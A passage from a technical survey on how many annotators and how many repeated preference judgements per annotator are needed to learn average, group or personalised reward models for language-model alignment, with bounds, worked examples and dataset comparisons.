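Davezies and colleagues also show that there is no ambiguity when α takes at most T/2 distinct values. The same argument applies to rewards. If there are only two types of annotator, four judgements per person determine both types and their shares exactly, even if the developer doesn't know there are only two. Four judgements can be insufficient only when there are more than two types.

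Pakel and Weidner (2023), in *Bounds on Average Effects in Discrete Choice Panel Data Models*, give a general method for constructing scores. A linear program assigns each possible set of answers a lower and an upper score, so that every possible person's quantity of interest lies between their two expected scores. Averaging the scores over people gives valid bounds on the average quantity, with a sampling error of order 1/√N. In their simulations of the logistic model, the bounds nearly coincide at T = 5 for most values of β. Their theorem assumes that the target is bounded, and the reward difference is bounded once D is fixed. Subtracting 0.25 from the cubic score and adding 0.25 to it gives a lower and an upper score of this kind. These put the average in the first mirrored population between 0.37 and 0.87, which is enough to choose a.

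### What depends on the logistic formula

The rule about moments and the results on coins assume only that each person has a fixed probability of picking a, so they hold for any choice formula. The duality also holds for other formulas, with the inverse of the formula in place of the log-odds. The rate tanh(D/4)^m, the scores based on H_k and the results of Davezies and colleagues apply only to the logistic case. Pakel and Weidner's recipe works with any formula that the analyst knows. They also describe earlier bounds by Chernozhukov and colleagues that need no formula, only that people's behaviour is stable over time. However, those bounds are on probabilities, and converting a probability into a reward requires a formula.

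If the formula is wrong, more repeats give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. An annotator whose rewards for two answers differ by 8, but who slips on 2% of judgements, picks the better answer 99.0% of the time, a log-odds of 4.6. With more repeats, the estimated reward difference converges to 4.6 instead of 8.

### Annotators who remember their answers

The calculations assume that a person's judgements of the same pair are independent given that person's rewards. But people who recognise the pair may repeat their first answer. If everyone did, m judgements would give no more information than one. Partial memory may be worse, because answers repeated from memory look the same as a strong preference.

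In the first mirrored population, suppose each annotator in the strong group makes a fresh judgement each time, while those in the mild group always repeat their first answer. With three judgements per annotator, the mild group's average score under the cubic falls from −1.5 to −2.6. This lowers the overall average from 0.62 to −0.09, so the method picks b, the worse answer, and adding annotators would only make it more likely to make this mistake.

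Aiyer and Shao's guarantees assume that repeated comparisons are independent, and their experiments use simulated populations, so neither shows how real people would behave. A developer could space the repeats out, mix them with other pairs or swap the order of the answers. These precautions presumably help, but a method that relies on the difference between two and three identical choices is sensitive to error if annotators remember even a little of their earlier choices.

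### Different pairs in place of repeats

An annotator can judge a different pair instead of repeating the first one if the developer knows how the two pairs are related. For example, suppose rewards are linear in known features and another prompt has two answers with the same feature difference as a and b. Every annotator's reward difference is then the same for both pairs, so judging the second pair counts as judging the first again, but the annotator has no earlier answer to remember.

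Pairs with a smaller feature difference can be even more useful. Halving the feature difference also halves the difference between each person's rewards for the two answers. Under the logistic formula, 54.3% of the first mirrored population then picks the answer corresponding to a, compared with 45.7% of the second. If about 370 people each judge this pair once, that is enough to tell the populations apart with 95% accuracy.

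If a pair's feature difference is c times that of a and b, its win rate for small c is about ½ + c·x̄/4, where x̄ is the average reward difference between a and b. Multiplying the excess over ½ by 4/c estimates x̄ without any repeated comparisons. For the first mirrored population, where x̄ = 0.68, the estimate is 0.34 at c = ½, 0.57 at c = ¼ and 0.66 at c = 0.1. The standard error is about 2/(c·√N), so with 10,000 people it rises from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.2 over the same values of c. Dividing by c also magnifies errors in the model. If the average reward difference on the quarter-size pair is off by 0.05 because rewards aren't quite linear, the estimate of x̄ is off by 0.2.

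A greater variety of pairs doesn't help without a known link between them. Tian and colleagues extend their result to people who each have several biased coins, such as one for every pair. The error in the recovered joint distribution of biases still falls like 1/m, where m is the number of flips of *each* coin. Pakel and Weidner's method can use a weaker link. In one of their examples, each person has a baseline and a personal weight on a circumstance that varies between periods, and the distribution of both can take any form.

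The correction that Shirali and colleagues propose for DPO requires the probability that one person would pick the same answer twice, but their data can consist of two labels by one person on *different* pairs. They train a model to predict the probability that a person picks the second answer in both pairs, then give the model the same pair twice. If the training data contain no real repeats, that prediction is an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on how well the model has learned which preferences tend to occur in the same person.

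## Needing fewer pairs when annotators share features

An annotator can judge new pairs instead of repeating old ones if the developer knows which features link the pairs, but developers usually don't. A language model represents each answer with thousands of raw features, and people's rewards may depend on only a few combinations of them. If those combinations are the same for everyone, all annotators' labels help find them, and each person's labels only have to determine a few weights.

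### The model and its assumptions

In Park and colleagues' reward model, θ_i·ψ(s, a), only the weights θ_i differ between annotators. In the simplest case, each of the k shared features in ψ is a weighted sum of the d raw features. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and N = 1,000 annotators, a method that treats the annotators separately must estimate 4,096 weights for each of them. A method that uses shared features estimates dk = 40,960 numbers for the features and Nk = 10,000 for the weights, or about 51 per annotator. It must know who gave each label, and Zhong and colleagues also assume this in their version of the model.

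Theorem 3.1 of Park and colleagues gives an upper bound on the loss of personal policies in this model. It assumes realisability, meaning that one ψ among those the method considers fits every annotator's reward exactly. It also assumes that the annotators are diverse, meaning that the k × N matrix with their weights as columns has a smallest squared singular value of at least a constant times N/k. When the weights have length at most 1, the k squared singular values sum to at most N, so under this assumption no direction falls far short of an equal share. If only two of the 1,000 annotators cared about the tenth feature, the smallest value would be at most 2, compared with an equal share of 100. The labels would then contain little information about that feature.

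The shared features must also be unique up to rotation. Rotating the features and every annotator's weights together leaves all rewards unchanged, so labels can't determine the rotation, and learning a policy doesn't require it. Park and colleagues prove uniqueness for linear features with orthonormal weights. As worded, the assumption fails for any family that contains both ψ and 2ψ, because 2ψ with halved weights gives the same rewards as ψ, but no rotation turns one into the other. Many neural networks can rescale their outputs like this, so the developer has to fix the scale of the features first.

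Finally, there must be enough pairs that the measured feature covariance is within 10% of the true covariance for all candidate features at once. For linear features, this takes on the order of d pairs. The method checks its fit on each annotator's own pairs, so the proof appears to need roughly 4,096 pairs from *every* annotator.

### What the features cost and what the weights cost

Leaving out logarithms, the coverage factor and the constants for the reward range, Theorem 3.1 bounds the squared loss by

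k·(dk + Nk)/(N·N_p) + k/N_p.

The first term pays for the features and the second for one person's weights. Multiplied out, the bound is

dk²/(N·N_p) + k²/N_p + k/N_p.

The table shows how many pairs each annotator must judge to reduce the loss to 0.1 if all the omitted factors equal 1. The numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Bound on the squared loss | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
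|---|---|---|
| Separate learning, d/N_p | 410,000 | 410,000 |
| Theorem 3.1 | 52,000 | 11,400 |
| Unknowns divided by labels, (dk + Nk)/(N·N_p) | 5,100 | 1,040 |
| Features known in advance, k/N_p | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Sharing features cuts the number of pairs guaranteed to be enough by a factor of 8 when there are 1,000 annotators, but with fewer than about 100, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the one for learning separately. An annotator who joins later can use the features already learned from others' labels, and essentially the same bound applies to them by Theorem 3.2.

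The bound in Theorem 3.1 is about k times larger than the one in the third row, a factor of √k in the loss. Park and colleagues leave this gap between their upper and lower bounds for future work. The gap comes from how their proof bounds the error in the features. Fitting all the labels gives a squared prediction error of about (dk + Nk)/(N·N_p), averaged over annotators, which the proof then converts into an error in the features themselves. A direction that receives only 1/k of the total weight can have a squared error k times as large without raising the average, so the conversion multiplies everything by k. This includes the contribution from the Nk unknown weights, which produces the k²/N_p term even though k/N_p already accounts for estimating the weights.

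The k²/N_p term is probably avoidable. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) study the same structure in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, with numerical answers instead of choices. They bound the squared error for a new person who gives n₂ answers by dk²/(N·N_p) + k/n₂, up to logarithmic factors. They note that a similar bound by Du and colleagues has an extra term, which is k²/N_p in the notation used here. Their own method avoids this term, but their proof requires normally distributed features.

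### A lower bound for learning the features

The personalised lower bound of order √(k/N_p) holds even for a method that knows ψ, so it can't show what learning ψ costs. Theorem 5 of Tripuraneni and colleagues does this for numerical answers. With probability at least ¼, every method's estimate of the space spanned by the k features is off by at least a constant times

√(dk/(N·N_p)),

measured by the sine of the largest angle between the estimated space and the true one.

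The proof fixes the annotators' weights and leaves only the space unknown. Specifying a k-dimensional space in d dimensions takes k(d − k) numbers, so a great many spaces lie some distance apart but produce nearly the same data. A variant of Fano's method based on the chi-squared divergence then gives the bound. A separate construction uses two spaces that differ only in a direction to which the annotators give almost no weight. As that weight shrinks, the number of labels needed grows without limit, so some form of diversity is necessary.

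A comparison label is no more informative than such an answer. If a reward difference shifts by δ, the KL divergence is at most δ²/8 for a label and δ²/2 for a numerical answer with noise of variance 1. The rate for policy loss also follows from a direct calculation, which is not a published theorem:

1. Split the annotators into k equal groups, and let group j care only about shared feature j.
2. Take d equally frequent prompts, each with two answers that differ in a raw feature of their own. Each group has a hidden sign on each prompt that determines which answer it prefers, so there are dk signs.
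3. If everyone spreads their labels evenly, m = N·N_p/(dk) labels bear on each sign.
4. The two-problem bound of 0.15/√m gives a worst-case loss of at least 0.15·√(dk/(N·N_p)).

This holds even if the method knows which group each annotator belongs to. Adding k raw features and letting each group place a known weight on one of them keeps the annotators diverse for every pattern of signs. As in the earlier constructions, the family must bound each reward separately rather than the sum of squared weights.

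We can also hide the weights by adding the problems behind the √(k/N_p) bound to the same family. The worst-case loss is then at least the larger of the feature bound and this weight bound. This matches the third row of the table up to a constant, so no known lower bound supports the extra factor of k in Theorem 3.1. With N_p = 2,500 in the worked example, the feature bound is 0.019 and the weight bound is 0.01, while the lower bound for separate learning is 0.19.

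### Two labels per person can reveal the features

Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that a method can learn the shared features when each person gives only a constant number of answers, far too few to estimate anyone's weights. The method averages y²·xxᵀ over all the data, where x is the vector of raw features and y is the answer, and takes the k leading eigenvectors. It needs on the order of dk people, up to logarithmic factors.

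This fails for choices because, if we code a choice as y = +1 or −1, y² is always 1 and the average contains no information about tastes. We can instead use products of two labels from the same person. Let β be the person's weights on the raw features, and suppose the feature differences x₁ and x₂ of two random pairs are independent and normally distributed. The average of y·x is then a positive multiple of β, so the average of y₁y₂·x₁x₂ᵀ is a positive multiple of ββᵀ. Averaging this over people gives a matrix whose k leading eigenvectors span the shared features. One label per person isn't enough in general, because if the population is split evenly between β and −β, both labels are equally likely for every pair.

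Two labels per annotator are enough in principle, but this simple method needs a very large number of annotators. In the worked example, with weights of length 1 spread evenly over the ten features, it needs roughly 30 million annotators to reduce the sine of the angle to ½.

### Fewer comparisons than dimensions

Research on metric learning considers another kind of sharing. Each person has an ideal answer u_i and prefers whichever answer x is closer to it, so the reward is

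−(x − u_i)ᵀM(x − u_i).

Everyone shares the matrix M, which describes which differences between answers matter to people. M has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each person's ideal answer adds d more. *One for All* (Canal et al., 2022) shows that, with N people, on the order of d + d²/N comparisons per person are enough to learn M and all the ideal answers. With d = 100, there are 5,150 unknowns for one person alone and about 105 per person for a group of 1,000.

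Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) show in Theorem 3 of *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each person makes d or fewer comparisons and the items are in general position, the comparisons give no information about M. This holds even with infinitely many people who each report the exact reward difference instead of a choice. For any wrong matrix M′, each person's comparisons give at most d linear equations in the d unknowns of that person's ideal answer, so some ideal answer always makes M′ fit.

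The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the ideal points that make M′ fit the data depend on which pairs each person saw. If the developer assigns pairs at random, tastes and pairs are independent, and averages can reveal M even when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose d = 1 and the items are at 0, 1 and 2. A random half of a large group reports the exact reward difference between items 1 and 0, and the other half reports the difference between items 2 and 0. The second average minus twice the first is −2M, whatever the ideal points are. If people report choices instead of exact differences, the developer doesn't observe these averages directly, and the problem of the mirrored populations returns.

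Wang and colleagues remove the impossibility differently, without assuming anything about how pairs are assigned. Suppose many items lie in subspaces of low dimension r, which might correspond to categories of answers, and each person compares items from only one subspace. Then only r coordinates of the person's ideal answer matter, and r + 1 exact reports from each of r(r + 1)/2 people can determine M within that subspace. Combining the results from enough subspaces determines all of M, which takes at least d(d + 1)/2 subspaces if they are lines.

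When N people per subspace each make m binary comparisons, the paper's bound on the squared error within a subspace is of order √(r²/(mN) + r/m). The r/m term does not shrink as N grows, because each added person's ideal answer is an incidental parameter, and estimating it from a few choices leaves a bias.

In simulations with d = 10 and 80 lines, two comparisons per person were enough for good estimates of M. With 60 people per line and four comparisons each, the estimates became useful once there were more than d(d + 1)/2 lines. The method also worked when items lay slightly off the lines. Even when M is known, finding one person's ideal answer still takes on the order of d comparisons by that person.

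### Predicting the choices of people outside the panel

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, state guarantees directly in terms of N and N_p. They compare a reward model's average prediction loss on the training labels with its expected loss on labels from the whole population. For a model chosen in advance and losses between 0 and 1, the two differ with 95% probability by at most

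(1/(3N))·[g + √(g² + 18·g·N·(V_w/N_p + V_b))], where g = log 40 ≈ 3.7.

V_w is the typical variance of the loss within one person's labels, and V_b is the variance in average loss between people. Adding pairs per annotator reduces only the V_w term. With V_b = 0.01 and 100 annotators, the bound stays above 0.042 for any N_p.

A trained model depends on the labels, so the bound must cover every model that training could have produced. Proposition 2 therefore adds the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models. Without further restrictions, the only limit given on that logarithm is proportional to the number of people times the number of possible prompts and answer pairs, which makes the bound useless in practice. Proposition 4 avoids this for logistic regression on a joined list of features for the user, the prompt and the two answers. Read literally, such a model adds the user's contribution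 to that of the answers, so it can't represent two users who rank the same answers differently.

The method that Barreto and colleagues propose doesn't have this limitation. It is the shared-feature model in two stages: training learns the features from the panel, and adaptation freezes them and fits a new person's weights by logistic regression. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, using simulated people. Each person liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. By default, 60 people labelled the training pairs, and each person had a 70% chance of liking each property. The model never saw the 13 properties and learned 32 features of its own. Its accuracy on 500 new people was as follows:

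| Labels from the new person | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

Thirteen likes and dislikes with these probabilities contain about 11.5 bits of information, and each choice provides at most one bit, so no method could reliably identify a person's tastes from ten labels. Ten were still enough for a fairly good prediction. Real annotators sometimes contradict themselves and would have to give more labels.

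Fitting a new final layer to an ordinary reward model's 1,024 features brought no benefit with ten labels. The model was trained without using annotators' identities, so its features apparently didn't capture how people differ.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that diversity among users is both necessary and sufficient for personalised alignment. One of its results gives an exponential rate under a strong condition: any reward function that would lead to a loss of at least ε₀ must also predict choices worse than the true one does, by at least γ in average log-loss. The probability that the best-fitting reward function after t labels is that bad is then at most

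2𝒩·exp(−γ²t/(128·(log K + 2B)²)),

where K is the number of answers per choice, rewards lie between −B and B, and 𝒩 counts the distinguishable reward functions. With K = 2, B = 1 and γ = 0.1, the exponent falls by 1 for every 93,000 labels. Since log 𝒩 typically grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, so does the number of labels.

### Sharing part of a fine-tuned model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each of its large weight matrices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share one thin matrix across all annotators and give each annotator their own version of the other. For a d₁ × d₂ weight matrix and thin matrices of sizes d₁ × k and k × d₂, the shared matrix has d₁k unknowns and each personal matrix has kd₂.

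Their Theorem 4.2 allows the shared structure to be approximate. It bounds annotator i's loss by the square root of a sum that includes the usual terms for the shared and personal parts, plus two terms that don't depend on N_p. One measures how much of the annotators' variation falls outside the best k shared directions. The other, b_i, is the squared distance between annotator i's true parameters and their closest approximation using those directions. In a remark on the theorem, Liu and colleagues state that the number of pairs needed for a loss of ε grows like 1/ε, but the square root in the theorem makes it 1/ε².

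They tested the method on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, measuring how often the model predicted the choices of the five most active annotators, who had 5,373 training pairs each. With Llama-3 8B, the best version of the method scored 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the scores were 66.93% and 66.13%. If the test set was the 1,238 validation pairs per annotator that they describe, the GPT-J difference is about one standard error, treating the two scores as independent. The best versions also began by training on everyone's labels together, so part of the gain may come from tastes that all five people share. The theory predicts only a modest benefit with five annotators anyway, since the number of pairs needed to learn the shared part is divided by just five.

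### An annotator whose taste lies outside the shared features

Suppose two answers have the same shared features, but one annotator values the first g more than the second. A method restricted to the shared features scores them equally. If it picks at random, it loses g/2 on average, however many labels it has from that annotator or anyone else. In Liu and colleagues' bound, b_i represents this error. The panel average can hide it. If 999 annotators fit the shared directions perfectly and one has b_i = 1, the average b_i is 0.001.

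*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind for reward models that can only approximate the true reward. Its proof applies Assouad's method to two sets of prompts, one where labels are scarce and one where the model class doesn't fit the true reward. The second set adds a loss of the same order as the largest approximation error, without an extra factor for poor coverage.

An annotator may still be better off with the shared features even if one that matters to them is missing. In the worked example, the lower bound for separate learning, 0.15·√(4,096/N_p), stays above 0.05 until the annotator has judged about 37,000 pairs. An annotator who loses less than 0.05 to the missing feature would need even more pairs before a separate model did better.

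The experiments by Barreto and colleagues test this case only partly. In one, the panel and the new people had different chances of liking each property, but the 13 properties stayed the same. Accuracy fell, though much less than for a model that ignores differences between people. In another, existing reward models served as annotators, and the method had to predict the preferences of a model it hadn't seen in training from 50 of that model's choices. Here the features learned from the other models might not capture the new one's preferences. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

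When a feature is missing, held-out accuracy stops improving, but the predicted probabilities can still look correct. Suppose the shared features imply that an annotator favours one answer by 1 on every pair, and a missing feature adds 2 on half the pairs and subtracts 2 on the others. The true difference is 3 or −1, so the annotator picks the predicted answer 95% or 27% of the time, or 61% overall. A model with only the shared features learns to predict 61%, which is right on average, and its accuracy stays at 61% however many labels the annotator adds. Including the missing feature would raise accuracy to 84%.

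From these predictions alone, the annotator looks like someone with weak preferences. When pairs are repeated, a person who picks the predicted answer 61% of the time on every pair makes the same choice both times on 52% of pairs, while the annotator in the example does so on 76%. About 40 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish the two with 95% accuracy, provided the annotator doesn't remember the earlier choices.

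## Choosing between more annotators and more pairs per annotator

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can recruit more people or ask each person for more judgements. The better choice depends on the target, so the developer has to settle several things first:

1. Choose the aggregation rule and the people it should serve, either a fixed panel or a wider population.
2. Estimate k, Λ and the reward range D.
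3. Find the smallest m that makes the target learnable.
4. Divide the budget between people and judgements.

The choice of annotators can change the outcome even with plenty of labels. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated letting small groups choose a language model for everyone. The US population as a whole did slightly better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse.

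To estimate k, a developer can fit models with more and more shared features until accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving. Λ can be calculated from the features of the compared pairs, using the current model's highest-scoring answers in place of the unknown best ones. D is harder to estimate. Someone whose rewards for two answers differ by 4 picks the worse answer about once in 56 judgements, compared with about once in 3,000 if the rewards differ by 8. Few studies could distinguish these two cases, so the developer usually has to assume a limit.

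### Dividing a budget for the average reward

Suppose the target is a population's average reward difference between two answers. Individual differences have a standard deviation of s, and a single label measures one person's difference with variance v. If N people each judge the pair m times, the estimated average has an error variance of

(s² + v/m)/N.

If recruiting a person costs as much as c labels, a budget of B labels pays for N = B/(c + m) people. The variance is then

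(s² + v/m)·(c + m)/B = (s²c + v + s²m + cv/m)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on m. Their derivative, s² − cv/m², is zero at

m = √(cv)/s,

where the variance is (s√c + √v)²/B. The best m doesn't depend on B, so a developer whose budget doubles should recruit twice as many people and ask each of them for the same number of judgements.

With s = 1, v = 4 and c = 20, the best m is √80, or about 9. However, v = 4 applies to people who are nearly indifferent, and labels from people with stronger preferences are noisier. If preferences are normally distributed around zero with s = 1, the average v is 5.3 and the best m is about 10. For the first mirrored population, s is 2.7 and the average v is 27, so the best m is again about 9. An m three times too large or too small raises the standard error by only 13%, so a rough value of m is good enough.

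The recruiting cost c varies more. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, gave contractors a paid trial of a few hours, and each comparison took about 10 minutes. A three-hour trial would cost as much as 18 labels. For simpler tasks, the same trial would equal more labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. At one minute per pair, a three-hour trial would cost as much as 180 labels, and the best m would be 27.

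The formula also assumes that every annotator labels the same number of pairs. In *WebGPT*, 5 of the 56 contractors provided about half the data. If every label has equal weight, differences between annotators average out no better than they would with 18 equal contributors.

At D = 4, nine judgements roughly meet the learnability floor. The remaining bias is then at most about 0.024, although the scores that achieve this can be noisier than v/m suggests. At D = 8, the floor for a loss of 0.01 is about 75 judgements, so the floor determines m rather than the formula. A budget of 10,000 labels would then pay for 105 people instead of 345.

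The floor matters more when each person has several unknown weights. As in the bound Λ√(k/N_p), roughly N_p/(kΛ²) of a person's labels help with each unknown. Putting this in place of m gives

N_p = Λ·√(kcv)/s.

For k = 10 and Λ = 2, this is 57 pairs per person, but m is only 1.4. At D = 4, two judgements can leave a loss of 0.34. Raising m to 3 takes 120 pairs per person, and raising it to 11 takes 440. If the developer knows the features well, pairs with small feature differences can replace some of these judgements.

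### Dividing a budget for the worst-off annotator

If the target is the smallest reward on the panel, recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few judgements from each. From the bound ¼·√(log(N + 1)/m), a worst-case loss of t requires at least

m = log(N + 1)/(16t²).

For t = 0.1, each person must give 15 judgements with 10 annotators, 29 with 100 and 43 with 1,000. Each additional person adds their own judgements to the total and slightly increases the number that everyone else must give.

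All the designs below cost 10,000 labels when c = 20. The standard errors assume s = 1 and v = 4.

| Annotators | Judgements each | Standard error of the population average | Lower bound on the loss for the panel's worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 345 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 180 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

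The best design for the average has a lower bound of 0.20 for the worst-off member. A panel of 50 looks much better in the last column, but only because the bound covers just those 50 people. Someone outside the panel may be far less satisfied.

Most developers can't question every user at this length. They can instead try to protect the worst-off group, using the average within each group. The earlier formula applies to each group separately, and the groups need similar budgets even if their sizes differ. Developers can define groups by demographics or infer them from the labels. On the Reddit summaries, Park and colleagues sorted annotators into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. With Llama-3 8B, these models predicted choices significantly better than a single pooled model.

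### What existing datasets can support

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. They also ran a survey in which 15,000 people each saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four fixed answers to each. The table compares these with other collections. In several of these collections, a "comparison" is a choice from up to four answers, which carries more information than a single preference pair.

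| Collection | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Goals it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | mean 18, median 19 | Population averages, if shared features link the prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | mean 65, median 67 | Population and group averages; personal rewards with few shared features |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 | 20 each | Comparing how countries or groups choose among fixed answers |
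| HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 115 | mean 1,473, median unknown | One pooled reward, because labels can't be traced to annotators |
| Reddit summaries, as used by Park and colleagues | 5 | 5,373 each for training | Personal rewards for these five people |
| LM Arena votes cited by Aiyer and Shao | 90,000 | mean 2.7 | Win rates, but not average rewards when people disagree strongly |

With ten known features and good coverage, the bound 0.15·√(k/N_p) for a personal policy is 0.11 at PRISM's median, 0.06 at Community Alignment's and 0.006 for the Reddit annotators. But the average of five unusually active annotators may not resemble the average of any wider population.

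PRISM participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so without shared features m is at most 1. Their ratings on a 100-point scale contain some information about how strongly they felt, though Kirk and colleagues caution that people may use the scale differently. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Those judgments show how much people disagree about a prompt, but they don't increase m for any one person.

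Zhang and colleagues still call Community Alignment the largest open-source multilingual preference dataset in a February 2026 version of their paper. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, builds on PRISM because few datasets have the features the study required.

### Experiments that vary people and labels

Several experiments have compared ways to divide a fixed number of labels, but they varied the number of labels per *item*, not per person. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to collect human labels for comparing two AI models. They fitted simulations to five datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety. One simulated model answered just as people do, and the other was slightly worse. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, with totals between 100 and 50,000 labels.

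For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to distinguish the models on at least one metric, and the design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item. Adding raters helped most with metrics that compare the full distribution of answers, rather than only the most common answer, as accuracy does.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the opposite for a different goal, predicting how a panel would label many items. Spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. The value of each extra label on an item fell quickly. On one dataset of emotion labels, the first extra label reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the next by 0.22.

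These results are compatible because a developer needs labels from many people to learn how opinion divides on an item, and many items for broad coverage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the Reddit data, describes the same trade-off. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

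An analysis that ignores who gave each label can underestimate how many labels are needed. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), used a toxicity dataset in which the same raters had labelled all the comments in each batch of 20. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 labels were enough to detect the worse model on most metrics. When it kept the batches and their raters together, five of the eight metrics needed 2,500.

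The variance formula explains the direction of this change. Nine labels from one person all reflect that person's tastes, so their average has a variance of s² + v/9, or 1.44 in the worked example. Treating them as labels from nine different people gives a variance of (s² + v)/9, or 0.56, which makes the study look 2.6 times as informative as it is.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models and compared eight methods on three datasets with five, six and eight users, varying the amount of training data. The number of users in each dataset stayed the same while the total number of labels grew, so the experiment can't show how many users a fixed total of labels should be divided among.

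It does show that the value of more labels per person depends on how much people disagree. On the Reddit data, where each user agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, nearly all methods performed about equally well. On the two synthetic datasets, which had more disagreement, separate reward models did much better than most alternatives, and a method that also shared information between users improved on them by up to 6%. For new users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each, the best method came close to separate models trained on the full data. But these users were simulated with reward models, so their choices were perfectly consistent.

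Kirk and colleagues varied the number of people instead. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants and used each group's ratings to select one of 21 models. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that the population liked less. Here too, the total number of ratings grew with the number of people.

None of these experiments trains reward models on a fixed total number of labels while varying how many come from each person. Community Alignment is large enough for such a test. About 1,800 of its annotators made at least 67 comparisons each, so a researcher could train one model on ten comparisons from each of 1,800 people and another on 60 from each of 300, using 18,000 comparisons in each case. Testing both models on the preferences of people outside the training panel would show which division works better.

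### Signs of too few pairs per annotator

When annotators disagree and their labels are pooled, sampling one answer a few percent more often can change which answer ranks first. A developer can check for this by giving some compared pairs more weight and refitting the model. If the ranking changes, that is one sign that more pairs per annotator may help the developer estimate rewards that don't depend on the mix of sampled answers.

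The answers may also be the cause. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards four broad kinds of values, with a model judge labelling every pair according to the chosen value. When answers were sampled in the usual way, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time. When one model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt, the win rate rose to 70–90%. More labels on the conventionally sampled answers would have helped little, because most sets of four contained no answer that expressed traditional values.

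Another sign is that individual reward models predict held-out pairs from the same person less accurately than a pooled model does. If this happens even though people disagree, each person has probably given too few labels. One person's result is rarely enough to tell. With Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons, holding out a fifth gives 13 test pairs, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 people reduces the standard error to 0.4 points.

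The developer should also keep some annotators out of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports training on labels from about 40 contractors and checking whether the results carried over to a separately hired group who produced no training data.

Conclusions may also keep changing as more annotators join. Changes in an average should shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of annotators, but they may still be large with 100 people. Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of that size ranked the models in PRISM very differently. The estimate for the worst-off annotator can keep falling even when nobody is dissatisfied. If everyone is indifferent and gives 25 labels, the lowest estimated reward difference is typically about −1.0 among 100 people and −1.5 among 10,000.

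A result that settles can still be wrong, because the mirrored populations produce a stable 50% win rate with any number of people. The developer should therefore also vary m, for example by discarding half of each person's repeated judgements. If the estimated average shifts by more than chance would explain, m is probably too small. This check also fails for the mirrored populations if nobody gave more than two judgements.

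### Worst-case constants and pilot studies

Lower bounds with explicit constants can rule out a budget but can't show that one is enough. For a panel of 100 and a loss of 0.1 to the worst-off member, the lower bound rules out fewer than 29 judgements per person. A method that estimates everyone separately needs about 4,800 per person to get all 100 estimates within 0.1 with 95% probability, even if everyone is nearly indifferent. The true requirement is somewhere in between. The theorems of Park and colleagues leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the requirement grows but don't give a number of pairs.

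For an average reward, a small pilot study is more useful. Suppose 25 people judge a pair ten times each, which uses the equivalent of 750 labels if c = 20. The developer calculates the variance of the 25 individual estimates and subtracts v/m to get s². If the true s² is 1, the estimate will typically fall between 0.6 and 1.4, giving a recommended m between 8 and 12. An error of that size raises the variance of the main study by less than 2%. The pilot also measures recruiting costs and how often people contradict themselves.

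Early labels can guide the choice of pairs as well. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a method that predicts choices from earlier votes or a model judge, then sets how often to label each kind of pair to minimize the variance of the final estimate. A pilot can also show whether more data of the same kind is worth collecting. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement.

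Pilots are much less reliable for rare groups and extreme preferences. A pilot of 25 people has a 53% chance of missing a group that makes up 2.5% of the population, and a 95% chance of including at least one member requires 119 people. If such a group could change the decision, the developer should recruit its members deliberately and weight their answers by the group's share of the population.
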